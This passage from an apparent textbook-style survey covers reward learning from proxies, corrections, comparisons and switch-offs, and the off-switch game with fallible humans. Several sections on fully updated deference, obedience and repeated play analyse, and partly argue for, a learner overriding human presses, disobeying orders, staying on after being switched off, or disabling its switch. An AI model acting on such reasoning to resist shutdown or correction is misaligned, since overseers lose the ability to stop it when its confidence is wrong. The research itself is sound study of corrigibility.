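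The bound applies to inverse reward design however well it interprets the proxy. A learner that computes a posterior from θ̃ and maximises the average reward under it is maximising a fixed reward function, which can't contain more information about r* than θ̃ did. The same is true of a learner that scores each trajectory by its worst case, as long as its reference point is fixed in advance. Caution works in Lavaland because the robot can nearly always reach the target over familiar terrain. In the second theorem's terms, p is then close to 1 for a kind of outcome that the designer has effectively approved, so the bound is small.

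Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. For any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy carrying no more than that amount and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline. This requires some of the best uninformed policies to turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find that level, and limiting optimisation also limits the good the agent can do.

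All three theorems concern a reward that the designer specifies once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens if she can keep revising it. They suggest that she could respond to the agent's behavior, or that the agent could ask her about outcomes it is unsure of, so she would not have to describe every acceptable outcome at the start.

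## Comparing and combining kinds of feedback

If the designer can respond to what the agent does, the learner soon has several kinds of evidence. She might write a proxy reward, push the robot's arm away from a vase as it acts on that reward, and later switch it off. Jeon and colleagues propose a choice model that covers all three, so a learner can compare and combine them.

### Six kinds of feedback side by side

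The last two columns of this table apply to a perfectly rational human, whose choice rules some rewards out completely.

| Feedback | Option set | What each option stands for | Rules out rewards under which… | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself | the other trajectory is better | Any feature that is the same in both |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have produced | Itself | any other trajectory is better | How the worse trajectories rank against one another |
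| Correction | Every push she could have given | The planned trajectory, bent by the push | a different push would have been better | Features that no push can change |
| Improvement | The robot's trajectory and her altered version | Itself | the robot's version is better | Whether a third version would be better still |
| Switch-off | Pressing or not pressing | Stopping there, or finishing the plan | finishing is better than stopping | What the robot should have done instead |
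| Proxy reward | Every proxy she might have written | The behaviour it produces in training | another proxy would have produced better behaviour in training | Features that never vary in training |

Corrections need the most elaborate grounding. Suppose the human pushes a robot arm upwards at one moment in its movement. She presumably doesn't want a path with a sudden spike in it. Jeon and colleagues therefore use

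ψ(Δq) = ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq

where ξ_R is the planned trajectory, Δq is the push, and A⁻¹ is a matrix that spreads the push smoothly over the rest of the movement while keeping both ends fixed. In the rug example, a correction rules out much the same rewards as a demonstration. But it gives no information about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there.

Some evidence about rewards is unintentional. If a robot arrives in a house and finds an untrodden carpet next to a paved path, the residents have presumably been avoiding the carpet, and the robot should too. Here the options are the states the house might have been in, and each stands for the histories that could have led to it. Researchers are still adding new kinds of feedback. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), for example, the human can move things in the scene instead of pushing the robot.

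### Multiplying the evidence

If the human's choices are independent of one another once the reward is fixed, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) · P(c₂ | r) · … · P(cₙ | r)

Each factor is the exponential formula with its own option set, grounding and β. The order of the choices makes no difference.

Take the designer who wrote a grass weight of −3 for the delivery robot, when her true weight might have been −1, −3 or −5. Later the robot plans to reach a target worth 10 in four steps, two of them on grass, and she watches without pressing the off switch. Each step costs 1. Finishing the plan is therefore worth 4 more than stopping if the true weight is −1, the same if it is −3, and 4 less if it is −5. With β = 1 and an even prior, the learner's beliefs are as follows:

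| True weight on grass | From the proxy alone | From her inaction alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| −3 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| −5 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The weight −3 is the most likely only when the two signals are combined, because the proxy is evidence against −1 and her inaction is strong evidence against −5.

Jeon and colleagues work through a longer example with a robot arm that moves near a person and a table. Its reward has three weights, for efficient movement, distance from the person and distance from the table. Only the ratios between the weights affect what the arm does, so Jeon and colleagues represent the candidate rewards as 1,371 points spread over one eighth of a sphere. They assume the human makes no mistakes, and each piece of feedback eliminates points.

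First, the designer writes a proxy with three equal weights, which produces the right movement in two training environments. The learner keeps every reward that would have produced the same movement there. Many rewards remain, and in two new environments some of them bring the arm too close to the person or give up a lot of efficiency to keep it near the table. The arm then shows her an inefficient movement that stays too close to the table, and she improves it. Her correction rules out the rewards that weight closeness to the table far above efficiency. Finally, the arm shows her two trajectories and she picks the more efficient one. Every remaining reward now produces the correct movement in all four environments.

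The learner still hasn't identified the exact weights, but it doesn't need them for these four environments. In a fifth, the differences between the remaining candidate weights might matter again. This case is an illustration that assumes error-free answers, not an experiment with people.

More kinds of feedback don't always produce a better reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained separate neural networks on six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, and averaged their predictions. The average did as well as the best single kind on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, but no better than a typical single kind on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task. Averaging is cruder than multiplying likelihoods. A badly trained network can make the average less accurate, but an uninformative signal barely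 changes the product because its likelihood is nearly the same under every reward.

### How far each kind can narrow the reward

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, tested demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switch-offs in a small grid world with two features. They assumed a perfectly rational human and measured the share of possible reward weights that each kind of feedback failed to rule out. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest share and switch-offs the largest. As the number rose to 20, comparisons became almost as effective as demonstrations, while corrections and switch-offs levelled off.

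With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward function the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and switch-offs. A single demonstration is equivalent to many comparisons, but they all compare the best trajectory with another one. Even unlimited demonstrations therefore can't show which of two mediocre trajectories is better, and in a new environment those two may be the only ones available.

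Switch-offs do badly because, as Larian and colleagues prove, a press gives information only about features that occur on the planned path. Presses also cannot rule out a reward that penalises all movement, because under that reward stopping is always better than continuing. The learner can reject this reward only when the human lets the robot continue. Larian and colleagues derive their switch-off constraints from presses alone, so they probably underestimate what a learner could infer from someone who watches attentively and seldom presses.

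Switch-offs did better than comparisons in one test, in which the robot crossed maps with patches of lava and the learner received feedback on randomly chosen situations. Two random trajectories seldom differ in how much lava they touch, so most comparisons were uninformative. Switch-offs tended to come just before the robot entered lava, which was by far the most heavily penalised feature. When an algorithm picked the most informative feedback instead, the other three kinds of feedback reduced average regret to zero on 50 lava maps, but with switch-offs it remained at 0.188.

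Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback of any of the four kinds from one environment can't determine the weight of a combination of features that never varies between the trajectories possible there. This generalises the problem of the missing lava in inverse reward design. Their algorithm therefore chooses environments first and feedback second. On the lava maps, it needed 12 environments on average to teach through switch-offs, compared with 5.5 for demonstrations. These results show how few examples could be enough when the teacher already knows the true reward. A learner that doesn't know the reward couldn't run the algorithm.

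### Choosing the next question

A learner that can ask questions has to pick them without knowing the answers. The standard method is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the human's answer. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the learner knew the reward r, averaged over the learner's belief about r. Without it, the learner would tend to choose questions on which the human has no preference and would answer at random.

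In the earlier example, the rewards r₁ and r₂ are equally likely, and option A is 2 units better than B under r₁ and 2 units worse under r₂. A perfectly rational human's choice between A and B gives the learner 1 bit of information, which is enough to identify the correct reward. The choice gives 0.47 bits at β = 1 and only 0.007 at β = 0.1. If A were better by the same amount under both rewards, the choice would give no information. The learner can also compare different kinds of feedback by how many bits they give, and can take into account how much of the human's time each kind requires.

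Jeon and colleagues tested a related rule, which picks the question likely to leave the fewest candidate rewards. A simulated human who made no mistakes answered ten questions about four grid worlds, and the learner was tested on four others. Demonstrations eliminated many rewards at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually eliminated more. A learner that could ask for either had lower regret than one limited to demonstrations and needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons. It generally asked for demonstrations early and used comparisons later for fine-tuning, an order that earlier researchers had fixed by hand.

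Which kind of feedback is most informative depends on how well the human demonstrates. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) calculates the information gain of demonstrations, comparisons and switch-offs for a human with the same rationality level β for all three. Demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but less informative than comparisons when β was low. A human with low β picks demonstrations almost at random from a huge set of trajectories, many of which reveal little about the reward. In a comparison, the learner selects the two trajectories and can leave out uninformative ones.

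In practice, β also differs between kinds of feedback. In a small study by Ghosal and colleagues, seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered comparison questions, which they found easy. The learner used tasks with a known reward to estimate each person's β for each kind of feedback. It then did better than a learner that assumed β = 1 throughout, especially when it could choose which kind to request. A learner that overestimates how reliable someone's demonstrations are will misinterpret them and request too many.

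People may also ignore a question, or find some kinds of question tiresome to answer. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) accounts for this in a robot learning to avoid side effects, such as breaking vases on its way to a goal. The robot groups similar situations together and asks most about the groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It chooses a question format based on how useful that format has been, how much effort it takes to answer, and how likely the person is to respond. In four simulated domains, the method avoided damage about as well as the best alternative, or better.

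The same experiments suggest that no fixed order of feedback formats would work everywhere. When the robot had to push a box, asking for demonstrations before corrections led to less damage with few questions. In the vase domain, where some damage was unavoidable, asking for corrections first worked better. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that every answer is accurate and that the robot already knows the human's preferences about formats. They haven't yet tested the method with people.

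A well-chosen question may still be hard to answer if the human doesn't know what it is about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) direct comparisons at the features that earlier feedback left unresolved and tell the human which features those are. In simulation, this targeting improved results by up to 30.8 percent over standard methods when there were few questions. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped significantly, and they helped more together. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies the same idea to demonstrations, having the robot explain what it is unsure about before it asks for one.

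### Getting more from designers

Asking for proxy rewards separately can also improve them. An engineer who tunes one proxy for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner et al.) lets her write one for each environment. The learner calculates the likelihood of each proxy in its own environment, multiplies the likelihoods, and plans with the posterior mean of the reward weights.

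Thirty people designed rewards for five grid worlds, and another sixty designed rewards for a seven-jointed robot arm working near a person and a vase. All were recruited online and adjusted the weights with sliders. Each person used both methods, writing a separate proxy for each environment and a single reward for all of them. Writing separate proxies took 51.4 percent less time on average, scored 84.6 percent higher for ease of use, and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments.

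Some of this improvement might have come from treating proxies as evidence rather than from writing them separately. To check this, Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single shared proxy. The separate proxies still led to significantly lower regret in both studies, so dividing up the work was useful in itself.

The benefit was smaller in follow-up studies with a wider range of grid worlds, where the method reduced time by 25.7 percent and regret by 43.6 percent. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five present, each separate proxy is as hard to write as a shared one, and with only two, both methods are easy. The time savings were significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants had an advantage over real designers because the researchers showed them the trajectory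 their reward was supposed to produce.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* breaks the design of a proxy reward into a series of small choices. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is programming an assistant to buy flights. She adjusts its reward until it picks the flight she wants from a training list, a nonstop one for $7. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the training list doesn't expose the omission. Ordinary inverse reward design can infer only that the $7 flight was the best on the list. The active version offers Alice two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but she chooses the second function, which shows that she would rather pay $2 more than fly overnight.

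Asking a designer to compare proxies in pairs can reveal more than asking her to pick the best from a large set. A perfectly rational designer who picks the best of five proxies gives one of five possible answers, but if she compares them in pairs, the learner can eventually work out her full ranking, which is one of 120. The lower places in the ranking matter because the best option in training may not exist in deployment.

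Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid world in which the robot should approach some objects and avoid others. A simulated designer answered 20 questions. After as few as five questions, small sets of proxies, even randomly chosen ones, gave lower regret than repeated use of the full set. The full set was better for the first question, so a learner might start with a broad choice and then narrow it. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further.

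Comparing two reward functions that differ in 20 weights would be hard for a real person. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also tried fixing most of the weights and asking the designer to set one or a few of the others, for example with a slider. These questions worked well even when she could adjust only one weight at a time. They also worked when the true reward depended on interactions between features and the proxies did not, because the learner uses only the behaviour that a proxy produces. But the simulated designer's errors exactly matched the learner's model of them, and the learner still could not learn about features absent from training.

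### The choice of feedback as evidence

Multiplying likelihoods makes sense when the learner decides what kind of feedback to ask for. A human who has several kinds available at once also chooses between them, and this choice is evidence about her reward as well. Jeon and colleagues call it the meta-choice. They model it with the same exponential formula:

P(kind i | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ(r)) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ(r))

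Vᵢ(r) is the reward the human can expect from giving feedback of kind i, allowing for her mistakes in giving it. β₀ measures how well she chooses between kinds. The learner multiplies the probability that she chooses kind i by the ordinary likelihood of the feedback she then gives.

Different rewards could explain why the human stopped the delivery robot before it crossed four squares of grass. Under one, she wants the delivery, which is worth 10, but each square subtracts 3. Under another, she doesn't mind the grass, but the delivery is worth −5. With β = 1 and an even prior over these two, her pressing the off switch raises the probability that she doesn't want the delivery only from 0.50 to 0.53.

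Now suppose she could also have nudged the robot onto a path that reaches the target without touching grass. If she wanted the delivery, the nudge would be worth 10 and stopping the robot would be worth nothing, so she would be much less likely to press the off switch. With β₀ = 0.2, the probability that she doesn't want the delivery, given that she pressed it, rises to 0.88.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with a goal and some lava, where a simulated human could either switch the robot off or correct its path. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the best choice. A learner that considered the unused corrections became more certain that lava was bad. In the other layout, a correction was best. Because the human could have switched the robot off instead, the learner inferred that she cared about reaching the goal. In both layouts,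 this learner had lower regret in new environments than one that ignored the alternatives, and its advantage grew with β₀. At β₀ = 0, when the human picks a kind of feedback at random, the two learners did equally well.

The learner won't know β₀ in practice, so Jeon and colleagues also tested the effect of assuming the wrong value. When the human did weigh the alternatives, with a β₀ of 2.5 or more, a wrong value changed the learner's belief very little. When she didn't weigh them at all but the learner assumed that she did, its belief was badly distorted and its expected regret was high. In the delivery example, if she never considered the nudge, the correct belief is still 0.53, but a learner that assumes β₀ = 1 would be more than 99.99 percent sure that she doesn't want her delivery.

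Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore the meta-choice, the human's choice of which kind of feedback to give, when the human seems to be poor at it. Someone who grabs the off switch in a panic probably hasn't thought about corrections, and a new user may not know that the robot accepts them. Effort also affects the choice, since pressing a button is easier than pushing a heavy arm onto a new path. Jeon and colleagues suggest modeling that effort so that the learner doesn't mistake a convenient choice for a considered one.

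## What happens when the human makes mistakes

In the basic off-switch game, the human stops every bad action and lets every good one through. Real people press buttons by accident, misunderstand proposals and panic. A learner that accounts for this has to weigh the harm from her mistakes against the harm from its own, and sometimes it will calculate that she is better off if it doesn't let her decide.

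### How many errors a learner will tolerate

The simplest model gives the human a flat error rate ε, which is the probability that she makes the wrong decision, whatever the stakes. With G and L again standing for the expected benefit from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones, deferring is worth G(1 − ε) − Lε, because she blocks a fraction ε of the good actions and lets through the same fraction of the bad ones. Subtracting the value of the best alternative gives

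Δ = min{G, L} − ε(G + L)

When the human makes no errors, this is the same as the earlier result for a perfectly rational human. Otherwise, the learner defers only while the error rate ε is below min{G, L}/(G + L).

In the +10/−20 example with 70/30 odds, the limit is 6/13, so the learner defers to anyone who errs less than about 46 percent of the time. If the learner becomes 98 percent sure the action is good, G is 9.8, L is 0.4, and the limit drops to about 4 percent.

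| Probability that U = +10 | Highest error rate at which the learner defers | Expected U after a press, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46% | −13.8 |
| 0.90 | 18% | −5.0 |
| 0.98 | 3.9% | +5.3 |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | +7.5 |

The last column turns positive in the same row where the limit falls below 10 percent. For a learner that would otherwise act, deferring changes the outcome only when the human presses the switch, so it is worth doing only if a press would convince the learner that stopping is best. A press would not convince the learner that is 98 percent confident, because it raises the probability that the action is bad only from 2 percent to 16 percent, and the learner still expects to gain 5.3 by acting. The human judges nine actions out of ten correctly, but nearly all the actions she sees are good, so 84 percent of her presses would be mistakes.

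In a version of the hotel example in which the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, Neth finds that the assistant stops asking once her error rate exceeds about 1.2 percent. He points out that for any error rate above zero, a confident enough assistant will not ask. Errors might also arise because the assistant mishears Alice, or because she lies or deceives herself about what she wants. Neth doubts that designers could avoid the problem by making the assistant believe that people never send misleading signals. Many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate model of people. An assistant with that belief would also take every mistaken approval as proof that the action was good.

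### Blocking good actions and approving bad ones

The two kinds of mistake have very different effects. Wängberg and colleagues allow a separate error rate for each. If the human blocks a fraction e₊ of good actions and approves a fraction e₋ of bad ones, deferring beats acting when

L · (1 − e₋) > G · e₊

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the good she blocks. This version corrects a misprint in the published corollary. A confident learner has more reason to bypass a supervisor who blocks good actions than one who misses bad ones. At 98 percent confidence, for example, it won't defer to someone who catches every bad action but blocks 5 percent of the good ones, but it will defer to someone who misses half of the bad actions and never blocks a good one.

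Wängberg and colleagues treat the fallible human as a perfectly rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal, which lets them derive their result for any belief and any pattern of errors. Chance decides whether the action is good and whether she shares the learner's goal, which gives four small games. In two of them the players want the same thing, and in the other two one player's gain is the other's loss. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who tries to minimise her own utility is an artificial model of human error. The objection is weak when she has only two options, because the wrong option is then also the worst one. With three or more, a person who errs would often pick an option between the best and the worst, so the model would exaggerate the damage.

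### Noisy decisions and a normal belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the exponential choice rule instead of a flat error rate, so the human lets an action of value U proceed with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU))

They assume that the learner's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prove that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which she becomes more likely to let an action proceed as it gets better. A correction is a decision that goes against the learner's best guess, so she corrects the learner by pressing the switch when μ is positive and by letting the action proceed when μ is negative.

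The proof depends on a property of the normal distribution. The slope of its density at u is −(u − μ)/σ² times the density itself. Integrating by parts then gives, for a smooth function f like this one,

E[U · f(U)] = μ · E[f(U)] + σ² · E[f′(U)]

With π in place of f, deferring is worth μ · E[π] + σ² · E[π′]. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves σ² · E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability of a press. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. The term μ · E[π] is then −|μ| times the probability that she lets the action proceed. Both cases give the formula. (The published proof sketch swaps the two cases, but the theorem is correct.)

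The second term, |μ| · Pr(correction), is what the learner would lose if her corrections had nothing to do with U, like lightning strikes. The first term is what it gains because they do depend on U. For the exponential rule, the average slope is

E[π′] = β · E[π(1 − π)]

The slope is small if β is low, because the human's decisions then barely depend on the action's value. It is also small if she is almost certain to make the same decision every time, because π(1 − π) is then close to zero. If her decisions got worse on average as the actions got better, the slope would be negative and the learner would never defer.

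For a belief with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the terms are as follows:

| Human's β | σ² · E[π′] | \|μ\| · Pr(correction) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 0.704 | 0.309 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.191 | 0.452 | −0.26 |

A learner with μ = 0 loses nothing on average from a random correction, so it defers to anyone whose decisions are even slightly better than chance. At the opposite extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer him an off switch. The car is confident that it should keep driving safely, and a toddler is unlikely to recognise a fault in its driving or respond well to one. If the car estimates that the journey is worth 10, give or take 1, and the toddler's β is 0.05, he would press the switch 38 percent of the time, and deferring to him would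 lose about 3.8 units. The argument depends on the child's limited understanding, so it doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

### The problem of fully updated deference

A car that is confident enough in what it has learned will treat a competent adult like a toddler, as someone who can't judge its driving. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised this as an objection to the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley. The objection is that a learner defers only because it is uncertain, so once it has learned all it can from the human, it will stop deferring and pursue its own estimate of her goals. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses the dispute.

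The learner can stop deferring quickly. Suppose the human errs 10 percent of the time, and the learner with 70/30 odds gets the chance to take the same action every day. On the first day it defers, and she lets the action proceed. Its confidence rises to 95 percent, which lowers the error rate it will tolerate to 8.7 percent, so it acts without asking from the second day on.

A learner that can foresee this may also resist being switched off while it is still uncertain, so that it can finish learning and then act alone. The earlier learner that disables its switch to run a perfect test is a simple example.

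The main reply is that the learner is then right to override her. If the evidence supports the learner's 98 percent confidence, a human who errs 10 percent of the time gets 9.4 on average from a learner that acts and 8.8 from one that defers, so she would want it to act. The learner also still treats her decisions as evidence. If it saw her press the switch twice, and the two decisions were independent, its probability that the action was good would fall from 98 to 38 percent and it would stop.

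Neth accepts that overriding can look reasonable when the learner's prior is reasonable. But if the odds should have been 70/30 and a bad prior made the learner 98 percent sure, acting is worth 1 and deferring is worth 5.7. Acting then loses the human 4.7 units on average, while the learner calculates a gain of 0.6. Researchers made the learner uncertain because nobody can reliably write down the correct reward, and Neth expects the correct prior to be just as hard to write down. He applies this to Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant that was confident in the plan and allowed for the human making mistakes might carry it out without asking.

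Both sides can accept the calculation. They disagree about whether the learner's confidence will be justified, and people want an off switch mainly for cases where it isn't.

### Obedience and value

Milli and colleagues treat declining obedience as a tradeoff for better performance. In their model, the human gives an order at every step, before the robot acts, so the robot can learn even from orders it disobeys. The human is noisily rational, and in the simplified version they analyse, each situation is independent of the last.

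They define the robot's obedience as the probability that it carries out the order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with carrying out every order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, because it repeats all her mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove three things about robots that infer the reward weights and act on their estimate:

- The best possible robot acts on the posterior mean of the weights. Its advantage is never negative.
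- This robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational.
- If a robot's estimate converges to the true weights, its advantage approaches the maximum possible. Its obedience approaches the probability that her order is the best one.

A robot can therefore reach the maximum advantage only by ignoring her whenever she is wrong.

The simulations followed this pattern. In each run, the human had random weights on ten features, and at every step the robot chose from ten actions with random features. The robot's advantage rose towards the maximum while its obedience fell, until it followed only the orders that were right. With a noisier human, the advantage grew more slowly because her orders were weaker evidence of her weights, but it ended up higher because the robot had more mistakes to correct.

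The robot in these simulations had an accurate model of how the human chose. No order was irreversible, and one bad step had no effect on the next. Under those conditions, a robot can reasonably disobey whenever it expects to do better on average. Milli and colleagues are more cautious. They think robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

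The estimation method affects how obedient a robot is at the start. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable. After a single order, some weights usually make that order the best action. Scaling these weights up makes the order more probable, so if the cap on their size is high enough, the best-fitting weights give the order a probability above one half. The order is then the most probable action, and therefore the best one under those weights, so the robot obeys it.

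A robot that acts on estimated weights will not follow an order that no weights could justify. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The second is never the single best action, because any weights that make it better than the first make it worse than the third. Apart from such orders, the maximum-likelihood robot always obeys the first order it receives. A robot that uses the posterior mean may not, because a strong prior can outweigh the order. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot that acts on estimated weights obeys the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot does too.

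The same difference appears in the off-switch example. The human is more likely to press the switch if the action is bad, so a maximum-likelihood learner concludes that the action is bad and stops. A Bayesian learner that started out 98 percent sure the action was good carries on. Ignoring the prior protects the human when the prior is wrong, but it also discards useful information when the prior is sound. This protection weakens as orders accumulate, since the maximum-likelihood robot in the simulations also became less obedient. Designers could extend the protection by making the robot obey every order for an initial period. Milli and colleagues note that this doesn't reduce the advantage the robot eventually reaches.

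### Repeated play and the cost of asking

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so switching the learner off prevents only the action it proposed. Switching off a household robot would also prevent it from doing anything useful later. Suppose the robot could run one of two errands every day for 100 days, and a human who never errs presses the switch when it proposes the first, so that errand must have negative value. The second is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5 a day, and she would reject it if it were worth −5. If the robot stays on and proposes the second errand the next day, the expected reward is 0.5 × 99 × 5, or about 248 units. If it stays off, the reward is zero. A robot that maximised her reward would therefore treat her press as a refusal of the first errand and remain switched on.

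A third response, "wait", removes this incentive. It lets her refuse the first errand without ending the game. If she presses the switch instead, the robot can infer that the second errand isn't worth running either, so it has no reason to stay on. But she now has to judge everything the robot might do over the next 99 days, which is much harder than judging one errand. She will probably make more mistakes, which would increase the robot's incentive to ignore her.

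Smaller questions are easier to answer, but the robot has to ask more of them. Benavoli and colleagues add a cost for each message. They prove that any cost, however small, stops a learner that is certain of her utility from deferring, even if she never errs. In the notation used here, an uncertain learner defers to someone with a flat error rate when

min{G, L} − ε(G + L) > c

where c is the cost of asking. For the learner that is 98 percent confident, a cost of 0.3 units lowers the highest tolerable error rate from 3.9 to 1.0 percent. Benavoli and colleagues advise a human who values the off switch not to penalise the robot for messages. This advice has its own price, because her time really is limited, and a robot that ignored the cost of asking might check with her before picking up every cup.

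### Learning the belief from her choices

The analyses of the off switch so far have assumed a belief for the learner, but in the game that Benavoli and colleagues study, the learner has to form one from data. The human first sends it a list of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The learner uses these choices to estimate how much she values every possible recipe and how uncertain each estimate is. It then considers a new recipe and can adopt it, keep the old one or defer to her. She perceives the value of each option with some random error, so she often confuses recipes that are almost equally good but seldom confuses ones that differ greatly in value.

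The results match those of the original game. The researchers also simulated 1,000 games in which the learner saw 30 noisy choices. A learner that kept only its best estimate of the human's values never deferred. Three others, which represented their uncertainty with varying accuracy, did defer and made broadly similar decisions.

The single-estimate learner was bound to behave this way because it treats its estimate as certain. Even a rough representation of uncertainty restored deference, which is the more useful finding. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't build such systems on models that give only point predictions. Uncertainty is necessary for deferring to a fallible human but doesn't guarantee deference, since the learner that is 98 percent confident still acts instead of deferring.

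### When she cannot rank the options

All these models assume that the human has a definite ranking, even if she sometimes misreads it, but she may not have one. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the same researchers consider a person with two goals and no fixed rate of exchange between them. One option scores 9.5 on the first goal and 3.1 on the second, and another scores 9.1 and 8.9. Each option is better on one goal, so neither ranks above the other.

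A person who can't compare two options may, if forced to choose, pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to a learner that assumes she has a complete ranking. They point out that the usual way of training language models on human preferences creates this situation, because annotators have to pick one of two answers and can't report that they are unable to compare them.

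A learner that mistakes the human's inability to rank some options for error can stop letting her switch it off. Suppose she judges 80 percent of questions perfectly, and the other 20 percent involve options she can't rank, so she picks at random. If the learner asks everything twice, her answers will conflict on 10 percent of the questions. A learner that assumes she has the same error rate on every question would estimate that rate at 5.3 percent, since 2 × 0.053 × 0.947 is about 0.10. A learner that is 98 percent confident defers only when the error rate is below 3.9 percent, so it would stop deferring to her even on questions that she never gets wrong.

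The remedy is to let her answer that she can't choose, and to have the learner estimate several utilities instead of one. In a demonstration with 100 simulated choices among 60 options, this method recovered both hidden utilities, up to changes of scale that preserve the order of the options. People also sometimes fail to choose because two options are too similar to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues model this separately and again find that a learner must be uncertain to defer reliably to a human with this limitation.

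The paper also proposes a different basis for the off switch, in which the learner would compare outcomes first by whether it had obeyed a shutdown instruction and use task performance only to break ties. No amount of task reward could then justify ignoring the switch. This would avoid the problem of fully updated deference, because obedience would no longer depend on the learner's uncertainty. But it would also lose the benefit of overriding mistaken presses, so the car would stop even when the toddler told it to.

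### Telling biases from values

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations, but systematic ones don't. For example, a person might be 2 units better off going for a run each evening but always stay on the sofa out of impatience. If the learner assumes independent errors with β = 1, the odds it assigns to her preferring the sofa grow by a factor of 7.4 each evening, and by a factor of nearly 500 million over ten evenings.

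A learner could try to infer her biases and her values together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns her reward into behaviour, including all her biases. They then suppose that the learner already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Even so, many pairs of reward and planner explain her behaviour perfectly:

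| Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|
| Her real values | Her real mixture of reasoning and bias |
| Nothing matters to her | She follows fixed habits, whatever the reward |
| She wants to do exactly what she does | She always takes the immediately best action |
| She wants to avoid everything she does | She always takes the immediately worst action |
| The exact opposite of her real values | Her real planner, applied to the opposite of its input |

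More data can't distinguish between the rows, because they all predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories that make identical predictions. Either theory will do for prediction, but the choice between reward functions matters a great deal, because a learner that served the opposite of her values would do the opposite of what she wants.

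When two theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest program that produces it. No explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. A short program can build the second, third and fourth rows from the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The true explanation has to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and an accurate planner would have to reproduce the exact size of that effect for chocolate and for wine. The last row adds only two minus signs to the true explanation, so it is only slightly more complex.

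It is a theorem that, given a reasonable programming language, the degenerate explanations and the reversed one are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex, and support this with informal evidence about how much human judgements of rationality vary. The ambiguity between her values and their opposite doesn't depend on the conjecture.

The off switch has the same ambiguity. A human who errs 10 percent of the time and has reward U presses the switch exactly as often as one who errs 90 percent of the time and has reward −U, so observing the presses can never distinguish the two. The ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes the human is right more often than wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what counts as a mistake and no observation can establish it.

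Asking the human which of her choices were mistakes does not avoid the need for such assumptions, because her answers are also behaviour and the learner needs a theory of when to believe them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

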